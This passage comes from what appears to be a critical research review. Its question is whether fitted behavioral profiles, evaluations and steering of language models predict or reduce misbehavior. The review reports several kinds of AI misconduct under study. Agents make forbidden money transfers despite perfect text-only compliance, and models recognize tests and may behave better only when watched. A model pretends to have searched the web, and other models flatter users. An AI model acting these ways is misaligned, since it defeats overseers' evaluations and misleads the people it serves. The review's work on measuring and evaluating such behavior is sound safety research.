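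They then compared the rankings with scores on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models help with misuse such as cybercrime. Across 28 models, six of the 16 values correlated significantly with the HarmBench score. Models that ranked privacy, truthfulness or respect higher scored as safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), and models that ranked care, learning or sustainability higher scored as less safe (−0.48 to −0.55).

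This is the best evidence here that a model's choices in one test correlate with harmful behavior in another, but it doesn't yet show that those choices can predict the behavior of new models, because Chiu and colleagues found the six values using all 28 models and did not test them on others. Only the correlation with sustainability would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing 16 values. Several of the models also came from the same families, so there were fewer than 28 independent cases. A developer's safety training could improve both scores, in which case knowing the developer might predict a model's HarmBench score just as well.

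The paper also reports much larger effects within the dilemmas, but these effects deserve less weight. For example, actions that expressed truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve power-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled each action for both, and an action labeled truthful will rarely also be labeled deceptive, whichever model chooses it. These figures therefore partly reflect how the dilemmas were written.

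Fitted parameters have had even less testing against other behavior. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, fitted a learning model to 800 agents. All were copies of Llama-3.3-70B with instructions to be risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking. Each agent chose among nine locations, where the more distant ones paid more but carried a higher risk of attack. After 120 rounds alone, it played 60 with a partner, and the pair ended up midway between their two choices. One fitted parameter described the agent's taste for risk. Another, the social weight $w$, measured how far the agent moved toward its partner's expected choice. For positive $w$, the value of location $x$ is

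$$L(x) = w\,O(x) + (1-w)\,Q(x)$$

where $Q$ is the agent's own preference and $O$ is highest at the location where it expects the partner to go. At $w = 0$ the agent ignores its partner, and at $w = 1$ it cares only about matching.

After each paired round, the agents divided the credit or blame. Okada and colleagues defined egocentric bias as the credit an agent claimed for wins minus the blame it accepted for losses. Agents with a higher social weight were slightly less biased (r = −0.15), so the weight accounted for about 2% of the variation. The link was no longer significant after controlling for the distance between the partners' choices (r = −0.04). In people, the correlation was −0.25 before this control and −0.13 after it.

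The weight and the bias came from the same 60 rounds, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that the weight can forecast the bias. The rounds were in two blocks of 30, so the researchers could test this by estimating the weight in one block and comparing it with the bias in the other. The fit also has the boundary problem seen in the bandit studies, with the risk parameter at its maximum for 29% of the agents, compared with 5% of people. Claiming a little too much credit in a game is also very different from harmful conduct.

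Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the observation that the same tendency can be harmless in one task and costly in another. Suppose a system has to pick the pot with more money, and the red pot holds \$100. If the blue pot holds \$101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it holds \$200, only a much stronger preference does. Each task therefore has a range of acceptable tendencies, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and a system with tendency $\theta$ succeeds with probability

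$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the range, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. For a task with a range from −2 to 1 and $a = 1.95$, a system at 0 succeeds 95% of the time and a system at 2 succeeds 14%.

The team tested whether adding labels for the tendencies each question calls for helps predict which questions a model gets right. On benchmarks that the prediction rule had never seen, the labels raised the area under the curve by 0.019 on average, and 10 of 12 models showed a gain. The gain was close to zero when the training data included questions from the same benchmarks. The test covered correct answers, not harm. Each model had a separate prediction rule, which used the question labels but not the model's own measured tendencies. The result therefore supports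 describing tasks more carefully, but leaves open whether a model's profile predicts anything.

The same group has since prepared a much wider test. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 8,376 test items covering 28 tendencies, including risk aversion and impatience. The group has not yet used the battery to score any system.

### Safe answers and unsafe actions

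A text-only test should predict behavior best when the later task uses the same prompts and rules. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, made that comparison with two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The models handled money transfer requests under rules that limited each transaction to \$1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum into smaller payments. Each of 250 prompts ran three times per model, for a total of 1,500 runs. In one run, the model could only reply in text. In the other two, it had a working transfer tool, and the program blocked forbidden transfers in one run and allowed them in the other.

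The table shows how often each model broke the rules, in words or by trying to make a forbidden transfer.

| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
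| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Someone choosing between the two models by their text answers would have picked Llama, which broke the rules more often with tools. In text, Llama never broke a rule and Mistral did, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both. With tools, Llama broke the rules in 57% of runs on average and Mistral in 35%.

Two models are too few to show that text tests are usually misleading in this way. Both models are now old, and the prompts were deliberately difficult. But the study shows that a model can score perfectly on a text test and still commit frequent violations once it can act.

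Yu and colleagues also argue that counting only completed violations misses much of the risk. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. The general point is right, but the test's design may explain this particular gap. The category had 100 runs with tools, and the program blocked forbidden transfers in half of them. If Llama made 82 attempts, split evenly between runs with and without blocking, 41 would have gone through.

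### When the model recognizes the test

Even tests that involve actions can mislead if the model recognizes them as tests (which researchers call evaluation awareness) and behaves differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, provides the most detailed measurements from a developer. In the study, separate copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the model's work and judged whether each came from a test or from a real user. The copies correctly identified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Most of these judgments seem to have been driven by obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

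A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend), the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1% to 27% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how overseers might check or score the work appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment samples and in 0.12% of real conversations.

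These rates depend on how researchers measure them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the choice of which model wrote the "real use" transcripts could change the ranking of models by awareness. A question that drew out awareness well in one model could do little better than chance in another. Researchers can also use a model's internal activations instead of asking it questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use these activations to tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, although this does not show that the models acted on the difference.

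Evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found that changing test awareness shifted safety-related behavior by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model. But Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently, so a developer can't judge how much to distrust a score from a high detection rate alone.

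For forecasting, the variation between models in how test recognition affects behavior matters more than the average effect. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and model B in 5%. If recognizing a test halves both rates, the test still ranks the models correctly, and a developer who knows the size of the effect could correct the rates. If recognition cuts A's rate to 2% and leaves B's at 5%, A looks safer than B. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model appeared to recognize the tests too often.

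A language model can probably identify a game about a space explorer looking for gold coins on two planets as a test as easily as it can an exam question. Being tested may change a model's behavior less in a game where neither choice is wrong, but researchers would need to check this before treating a fitted parameter as evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

### Forecasts from real conversations

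The strongest forecasts come from the same OpenAI study, and they use no psychological profile. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A model that had not yet been released wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. Williams and colleagues used the rate of each kind to predict its rate after release. Because the prompts came from real users, GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in actual use.

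The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, so this was a proper held-out test, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for three releases were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

When the rate of a type of disallowed content, such as sexual material, changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all types of misbehavior, the method was right 84% of the time for changes that large. The 92% and 54% would fit 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, or 24 and 14 out of 26, so the comparison probably rests on few cases. The accuracy figures also leave out rates that changed by less than half, and a developer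 can't know before release which rates those will be.

Overall, the method did not predict behavior better than simply assuming that nothing would change. Its forecast was more accurate for 11 of 20 types of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, and its average score was no better (P = 0.66). Of the 11 types whose rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate for eight. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, but much of that probably reflects common kinds of misbehavior remaining more common than rare ones. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they may be able to fix.

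Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method. Using public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

This approach works by sampling the behavior itself under nearly the same conditions. To be useful, a fitted learning rate would have to predict behavior more accurately, or almost as accurately at a much lower cost. None of the studies above tried to forecast real-world misbehavior from a fitted learning rate. A profile could be most valuable for failures too rare to sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If some measurable tendency made such failures more likely, a developer could measure the tendency instead of waiting for the failure. Validating that link would still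 require enough failures to compare models. Tests designed to provoke failures might supply them, but the models might recognize those tests.

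## Changing a measured tendency by prompting, steering or fine-tuning

If a fitted parameter predicted misbehavior, a developer would want to change it. Clinical researchers use the term "target engagement" when they have evidence that a treatment changed the process it aims at. They also need evidence that changing the process improves an outcome people care about, such as a patient's mood. For an AI system, that outcome could be its conduct with real users.

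A treatment can change what it targets without helping the patient. *Under the Hood* (Nair, Rutledge and Mason, 2020) suggests that therapy trials could use fitted parameters the way Alzheimer's trials use amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. A fall in amyloid may suggest that a drug works even if memory scores have not changed, but it may also mean that the drug changed something that has little effect on memory. Nair and colleagues therefore require that a change in a parameter also bring benefits in daily life. They compare the problem to that of cognitive training programs, whose users often improve at the exercises without improving at much else.

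Suppose a treatment changes a parameter by $a$, and each unit of change in the parameter improves the outcome by $b$. The total benefit is then

$$\text{total} = c' + ab$$

where $ab$ is the part that works through the parameter (the mediated part) and $c'$ is everything else the treatment does. If the researcher assigns the treatment at random, the estimate of $a$ is trustworthy. The estimate of $b$ is not, because people who feel better for some other reason may also play the game differently. To pin down $b$, the researcher has to change the parameter in some other way as well, or at least show that it changed before the outcome did.

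### An early change during behavioral activation

*Early reduction in aversive Pavlovian bias as a mediator of anhedonia improvement* (Berndt, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) is psychiatry's best recent attempt to find both pieces of evidence. The patients had low mood and were waiting for the British health service to provide behavioral activation, a therapy that helps people act on plans rather than on how they feel at the moment. All of them were going to get the therapy, and the researchers randomized only when patients were tested, so 74 did the tests before and during therapy and 78 did them while still waiting.

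In the game, players saw one of four pictures and had to learn whether to press a button or hold back. For two of the pictures the right response won a point, and for the other two it avoided losing one. People tend to act when they expect a reward and to freeze when they expect a loss, even when this is the wrong response. Psychologists call the tendency a Pavlovian bias. In the fitted model, the weight on pressing the button is

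$$W = Q + b_{\text{go}} + \pi V$$

where $Q$ is the learned value of pressing, $b_{\text{go}}$ is a general readiness to act, $V$ is the value of the picture, and $\pi$ is the Pavlovian bias. The model has one $\pi$ for pictures that promise rewards and another, the aversive bias, for pictures that threaten losses. If a threatening picture has a value of −0.5 and the aversive bias is 2, the bias takes 1 off the weight. A player who would otherwise press half the time then presses 27% of the time.

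After three weeks of therapy, patients had shifted toward acting more for rewards and freezing less at threats, while the waiting group had moved slightly the other way (a difference of 0.65 standard deviations). Patients in therapy also reported more pleasure in life than those still waiting (0.53 standard deviations, P = 0.047). Those whose aversive bias fell more reported larger gains in pleasure, and the fall in bias mediated an estimated 1.67 points of the benefit on the pleasure questionnaire (95% interval 0.13 to 3.87). Unlike the CBT study by Brown and colleagues, this one had a comparison group of patients who had not started treatment.

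The evidence is still weak, mainly because so many patients dropped out. Only 23 of the 74 patients in the therapy group and 37 of the 78 in the waiting group completed both tests. Those who stayed may differ from those who left, and the two groups lost patients at different rates, so the randomization no longer guarantees a fair comparison. When Berndt and colleagues statistically estimated the missing data and analyzed all 152 patients, neither the change in bias nor the mediation was significant. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because three in five patients had missing results, but it means the positive finding depends on the patients who completed both tests.

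It is also unknown whether the bias or the pleasure scores changed first, since both changed over the same three weeks. The researchers tested whether an early fall in bias was followed by a later gain in pleasure, and the result was in the expected direction but just short of significance (P = 0.059). Scores on two other standard depression questionnaires improved equally in both groups.

The paper's claim that the change in aversive bias "fully mediated" the benefit of therapy goes beyond its data. The claim is based on the remaining effect of therapy not being significant, but that effect was 0.80 points, about a third of the total, and a study of 60 patients could easily miss a real effect of that size. The finding that the two biases moved in opposite directions is partly built into the main analysis, which used a single change parameter that raised one bias and lowered the other by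 the same amount. The paper also probably contains a misprint. It gives the average change in pleasure as +2.82 in therapy and −5.43 while waiting, a gap of 1.3 standard deviations. A change of −0.54 while waiting would match the reported gap of 0.53.

A high aversive bias at the start did not significantly predict a greater gain in pleasure by the final follow-up (P = 0.126), which is the most relevant result for choosing treatments. The researchers propose testing the bias as a way to decide who should get behavioral activation. If the therapy works by lowering the bias, people with more of it could plausibly benefit more, but they may also be harder to treat.

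Norbury and colleagues reported in 2024 that different components of therapy affect different cognitive mechanisms. Berndt and colleagues also cite targeted experiments in which different interventions seemed to engage different processes. A clinician who wants to match components to patients needs this specificity, because if every component moved every parameter by the same amount, a patient's profile would give no reason to choose one component over another. But this specificity concerns only $a$. A component could reliably change its target parameter without improving the symptoms of people in whom that parameter is unusual.

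### Steering fairness and patience

It is much easier to show that an intervention changes behavior in AI systems, because a researcher can run the same model with and without it hundreds of times. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted economic models to the choices of ten open-weight language models and then tried to shift those choices. They estimated patience and aversion to inequality. The introduction also mentions risk aversion, which they tried to steer but did not estimate.

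They measured aversion to inequality with the dictator game, in which the model decides what share $p$ of a pot to offer another player. It keeps the rest, and if the other player refuses, it keeps everything. A purely selfish player offers nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, while Google's Gemma 3 always offered zero. In the fitted equation, the value of an offer is

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha \max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta \max(2p-1,\,0)$$

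so $\alpha$ is the dislike of keeping more than the other player gets, and $\beta$ is the dislike of keeping less. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the inverse temperature.) A noise parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the offers scatter around the best one.

Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do. They are probably right about the direction, but the models' choices can't determine the size of the difference. An offer's value changes with slope $2\alpha - 1$ below an even split and $-(1+2\beta)$ above it. The predicted offers depend only on these two slopes divided by $\lambda$, so three parameters have to be estimated from two quantities. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the published values are about $\alpha$ = 1.48, $\beta$ = 1.82 and $\lambda$ = 0.31, but values of 0.81, 0.24 and 0.10 predict practically the same offers. If steering lowered $\alpha$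 from 1.48 to 0.81, that alone would not show that the model's behavior had changed, so the offers themselves are the better measure.

The offers depended heavily on wording. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the pot when told to advise the player and about 44% when told to play the part itself. Presenting the same payoffs as a currency trade pushed offers toward zero, and two Llama 4 models offered exactly zero. Assigning the model a persona, such as a secretary in Dallas, had much less effect. The choice among 60 personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any other model's.

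The researchers also steered the models' internal activations. They ran pairs of prompts that differed by a few words, one calling the model "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "a fair and equitable agent". They derived a control vector from the difference in activations and added it at various strengths while the model played. Although they built the vector entirely from the currency-trade version, it also shifted offers considerably in the ordinary dictator game, so the effect transferred to a new wording of the same underlying decision. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 moved toward equal splits.

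Patience was harder to steer. Each day in this game, an unemployed worker collects a benefit and gets one job offer, to accept for life or turn down in the hope of a better one. The lowest wage a player accepts shows how much the player values future income. The fitted discount factors averaged between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. Even at 0.8 per day, a model values income a week away at only 21% of its face value, which makes it far more impatient than people usually are. A control vector could set Phi 4's fitted patience almost anywhere up to about 0.85, but Gemma 3 did not respond at any strength.

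They made one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, and found no clear difference in how well the two worked. In one of their examples, a vector built from words about risk changed the fitted value for patience. This can happen because the worker in the game has some chance of dying each day, so both an impatient player and a cautious one will accept an early offer, and both are fitted as impatient. The fitted value therefore gives no basis for choosing between a remedy for impatience and a remedy for caution.

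Rewording the game also changed the estimates. Describing it as a job search instead of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's fitted discount factor by 0.46 but lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. So a prompt that a developer chose because it made one model more patient could make another less patient.

Cook and colleagues measured the effects of steering only within their games, so the study does not show what else the steering vectors changed. It also did not measure any outcome that could be judged better or worse. A fair split, for example, may suit a mediator but not a trading program acting for a client. CogBench likewise reports the effects of prompting only on scores within its experiments.

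### Retraining on preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went a step further and used fitted preferences as a training target. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each outcome a utility with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, chosen so that the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

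$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large gap between the averages makes the choice predictable, and large variances make it closer to a coin toss. The equation fitted the choices of larger models better, and Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that such models have coherent values.

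Some of those values were unwelcome. For instance, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of many people. To show that training could change such preferences, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer like a simulated citizens' assembly. A language model played the citizens, whose characteristics came from US census data, and the team trained Llama to match how their answers split on each question. On test questions, Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A plot of Llama's political preferences also showed less bias.

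Mazeika and colleagues present this as a change to the model's underlying preferences, unlike training that only changes its outputs. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the model was trained on answers to forced choices between two options, which are themselves outputs, and the test questions and political comparison also used forced choices. The only result from a freer format counts slightly against the claim. In open-ended questions, the model picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as mostly preserved, which is fair for a modest drop. But a developer wants the new preferences to guide what the model does, and the link between its stated preferences and its freer choices became a little weaker.

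### Retraining on consistent beliefs

Sycophancy is closer to a safety problem that developers have. It is difficult to measure because a user's opinion can be evidence, and a model that takes it into account may be reasoning well. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from sound reasoning by asking for the same probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person's opinion, and with the user's own opinion. A model that moves more for the user than for the third person is giving the user extra weight. The paper measures each shift in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where a shift of 1 takes a 50% estimate to 73%.

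Another test is whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with each other. The model estimates how likely an outcome is, and how likely some piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to the outcome after learning the evidence, and the model's error is the distance between its updated estimate and that value. The method doesn't require a known correct answer, so it works for moral questions and forecasts as well as for facts.

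Atwell and colleagues used this error to guide the training of a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. One method fine-tuned the model on the 600 of its own answers that best followed Bayes' rule, and trained it to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The other showed it pairs of answers and rewarded the more consistent one. Both methods reduced the Bayesian error, but their effect on sycophancy was more complicated, as these average shifts show. The model gave one answer per question in the first three rows and five in the last three.

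| Model and way of asking | Shift for a third person | Extra shift for the user | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one answer | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Fine-tuned, one answer | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Rewarded in pairs, one answer | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Original, five samples | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned, five samples | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Rewarded in pairs, five samples | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

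Fine-tuning cut the extra shift for the user by 90% when the model gave one answer, but much of the drop came from the model giving more weight to the third person. The extra shift is the shift toward the user's opinion minus the shift toward the third person's, so it shrinks when the model moves further toward the third person. With five samples, the fine-tuned model moved further toward the user's opinion than the original did. Starting from 50%, the original would go to about 62% and the fine-tuned model to about 68%.

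The paired method did better, with a lower total shift under both ways of asking, so training on a measure of consistency can reduce sycophancy. The evidence comes from one small, old model, tested on the same three kinds of question used in training (how a conversation will end, whether an act is moral, and whether it is socially acceptable). No one has tested whether the model would also flatter users less in ordinary conversation, or become worse at accepting corrections from users who are right.

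*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a different reward, the Bayesian Truth Serum, which scores answers by comparing them with one another, without needing to know which is correct. The experiments suggest that sycophancy fell because part of the score rewards rarer answers more. That may be useful, but it shows that a training method can work for a different reason than its name suggests. A model that has learned to prefer uncommon answers will agree with users less, but it may also avoid common answers that are right.

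### Reading the activations instead

A developer with access to the network's internals can try to skip the games altogether. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which they used to predict and reduce changes in a model's traits during fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how the method works. It starts from a description of a trait in plain language and compares activations when the model shows the trait with activations when it does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

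$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

The developer measures the trait by calculating how far the current activations point along $v$, and reduces it by subtracting a multiple of $v$ from them while the model is running. The control vectors in the Federal Reserve paper work on the same principle.

Developers can use a persona vector in several ways that they cannot use a profile of choices. They can both measure a trait and change it with the same vector, and they can detect the trait while the model is working, before it shows up in a finished answer. They can also score data before training on it, whereas a developer who only tests behavior would have to train on each dataset to find out its effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy arises in training, scored samples of up to 400 items from training datasets along an internal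 direction. One set of grade-school math problems scored above the average item (+0.072), and one set of preference data built from real chats scored slightly below it (−0.018).

Such scores can also reflect things other than the trait. According to the same study, human-written replies score differently from model-written ones partly because of their style. A high score for math problems might therefore reflect a real risk of sycophancy or just the way the solutions are written. The only way to find out which is to train a model on the data and then test its behavior.

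Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, looked for internal directions behind jealousy in eight models. They used stories in which a rival did better than the main character or in which the contest mattered to the character's sense of self. As a control, they also built a direction for the day of the week, which is irrelevant to jealousy. If the weekday direction had predicted jealousy as well as the others, the method would have been finding patterns in anything. They report that steering along the two jealousy-related directions raised or lowered the models' judgments of jealousy. The test measured how models judge stories, so the suggestion that suppressing these directions would reduce harmful rivalry between AI agents is still speculative.

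The main limitation of activation vectors is that an outside auditor usually can't read the activations of a commercial model. Cook and colleagues excluded GPT-4 and Claude because the models' weights are closed. By contrast, anyone can run a bandit game through an ordinary chat interface. The developer also has to name a vector's trait in advance, so a vector for sycophancy will not reveal other problems that nobody thought to describe.

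There is a trap in checking whether steering worked, too. If the developer adds $s$ times $v$ to the activations $h$ and then measures along $v$ again, the result is

$$(h + sv)\cdot v = h \cdot v + s\,\lVert v \rVert^2$$

A negative $s$ necessarily lowers the score at that point in the network, whether or not the model's behavior changes. Evidence that steering worked therefore has to come from something other than the vector itself.

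Steering one trait can also move others. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee and colleagues built steering directions for 12 traits resembling symptoms of depression or mania, such as guilt and risk-seeking. Models answered 30 questions about these traits in each of 50 rounds, and for each question they saw their previous answers to the other 29. The researchers steered one trait during the first 25 rounds only. Steering a depressive trait activated the other depressive traits, and many stayed active after the steering ended. The effect was stronger in larger models.

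Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so in this setup the effect could persist after steering ended only through the earlier answers in the prompt. In any long conversation, switching off a control vector does not remove what the model has already written, which remains part of the input for later answers.

### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and its effects can reach well beyond the training task. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on 1,000 everyday situations with four possible responses each. One version learned to pick depressive responses, such as staying away from a party for fear of bringing everyone down. Another learned to pick paranoid ones, such as closing the blinds because a neighbor glanced at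 the house. The models output only the number of the chosen response, so they were not trained to write gloomy or suspicious text.

A Llama version trained on healthy choices assigned a probability of 0.40 to "grateful" when asked to continue "I feel". For the depressive version, the most likely words were "tired", "sad" and "nothing". The researchers also gave the models standard questionnaires for depression and paranoia. The table shows the average probability that versions of Qwen assigned to the unhealthy answers.

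| Choices used in training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Negative in general | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The questionnaires are fairly close to the training task, since the depression items also ask for a number from 1 to 4. The sentence completions are better evidence that the change spread beyond that task, although they come from only ten prompts. The models' probabilities also changed on unrelated factual prompts, such as one about the capital of France. The depressive and healthy versions of Llama differed on these by more than half as much as on the psychological prompts. In the other three comparisons, the difference was between a quarter and a third as large. Probabilities can shift without the answers becoming wrong, and Milano and Marocco did not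 test whether the answers became wrong or what the models would do as agents.

These results are encouraging for developers who want to treat a harmful tendency, because training on choices alone can alter how a model responds in situations it never practiced. But training on responses that were merely negative raised both scores, as the bottom row of the table shows, so a small difference in how developers choose their examples can decide whether a remedy affects one tendency or several. A developer who trains a model to doubt users more, to reduce sycophancy, should check whether it has also become suspicious of them. Milano and Marocco leave open whether further training could reverse the changes.

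### Training on the measure

Narrow training can also improve the score without changing behavior elsewhere. Suppose a system keeps calling a broken tool because it learns too little from failures, and its fitted learning rate on the two-planet bandit game is 0.15. The developer fine-tunes it on thousands of such games until the rate reaches 0.6. The system may have learned to learn more from failures in every task, or only to name the other planet when a prompt mentions planets and the last trip found no gold. Both would produce the same choices in the game and therefore the same fitted learning rate, so the developer can distinguish them only by testing the system on a task with a broken tool.

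Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and the easiest thing to learn is often a rule tied to the wording of the test rather than the broader lesson. Before training, the score may have been a decent guide to conduct, because whatever made a model slow to learn in the game also made it slow elsewhere. Training on the game can break that connection, and a correlation found in models without that training is then weak evidence about the trained model.

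The sycophancy results show a similar failure in practice. The fine-tuned model's score for favoring the user fell sharply, partly because the model had begun to defer more to everyone. The loophole was in the scoring formula rather than in the wording of the questions. Another loophole is possible if a model can recognize tests, as GPT-5.2 could, because it might learn to behave well only when tested.

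A developer can run into a milder form of the problem without training on the measure. Suppose the developer makes ten fine-tuned versions of a model, measures each once and keeps the one with the best score. That version will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. If the measurement has a reliability of 0.5, about half of that lead is luck and will disappear when the developer measures again.

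Testing the chosen version again with fresh questions would reveal whether its score was luck, but not whether it had learned a rule that applies only to the test. To check for such a rule, the developer needs a task that differs from the training games in both wording and structure and that wasn't used to choose the version. It would also help to fine-tune a second copy of the model for just as long on unrelated material, because fine-tuning of any kind can shift a model's behavior. The version of Qwen trained on random choices, for example, had a depression score of 0.32, compared with 0.13 for the healthy version. Without the second copy, the developer could credit the remedy with a change that any training would have caused.

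## Testing whether the profile picks the better intervention

An intervention that reliably changes a tendency may not be the best one for a particular system. Researchers have to compare interventions to find out whether a profile helps a developer choose between them.

In an invented example, half of a group of models score high on a fitted parameter and half score low. The table shows by how many percentage points each of two interventions cuts the failure rate.

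| Models | Intervention A | Intervention B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Low-scoring | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The earlier regression for patients also describes these results, with different coding. Let $Y$ be the cut in failures, let $P$ be ½ for a high-scoring model and −½ for a low-scoring one, and let $T$ be ½ for intervention A and −½ for B. Then

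$$Y = b_0 + b_1 P + b_2 T + b_3 P T + \text{error}$$

- $b_0$ is the average cut across all models and both interventions, here 5 points.
- $b_1$ is the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring models, averaged over the interventions. Here it is 0.
- $b_2$ is the average advantage of A over B, here 1 point.
- $b_3$ is the interaction, the amount by which A's advantage differs between the two kinds of model. Here it is 6 − (−4) = 10 points.

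The meaning of $b_2$ depends on how the variables are coded. If they are coded 0 and 1, as in the earlier equation, with 0 for low-scoring models and for intervention B, $b_3$ is still 10 but $b_2$ becomes −4. This $b_2$ is A's advantage in low-scoring models only, so a reader who took it for the average advantage would wrongly conclude that B is better overall.

If the profile score $P$ is continuous, intervention A's advantage is $b_2 + b_3P$, which is zero at $P = -b_2/b_3$. The profile can change the choice of intervention only if some systems score above that point and others below it.

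### How accurate the matching has to be

If the developer uses the profile to pick an intervention and chooses the better one for a fraction $q$ of the models in each half, failures fall by an average of $2.5 + 5q$ points.

| Policy | Average cut in failures |
|---|---|
| A for every model | 5.5 points |
| Perfect matching | 7.5 points |
| 70% correct matching | 6.0 points |
| 60% correct matching | 5.5 points |
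| Coin toss | 5.0 points |

At 60% accuracy, the developer has paid for a profile and gained nothing over using A everywhere. Below that, the profile does harm.

Measurement noise alone takes away much of the possible gain. If a model's true score decides which intervention suits it, and the developer splits the models at the median, the developer matches about 73% of models correctly at a reliability of 0.43, the average for single-session estimates in the study by Pike and colleagues. The average cut is 6.1 points, so the developer gets 0.6 of the 2 points that perfect matching would add. A real parameter would do worse, because it would only partly determine which intervention suits a model.

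### Why interactions need large samples

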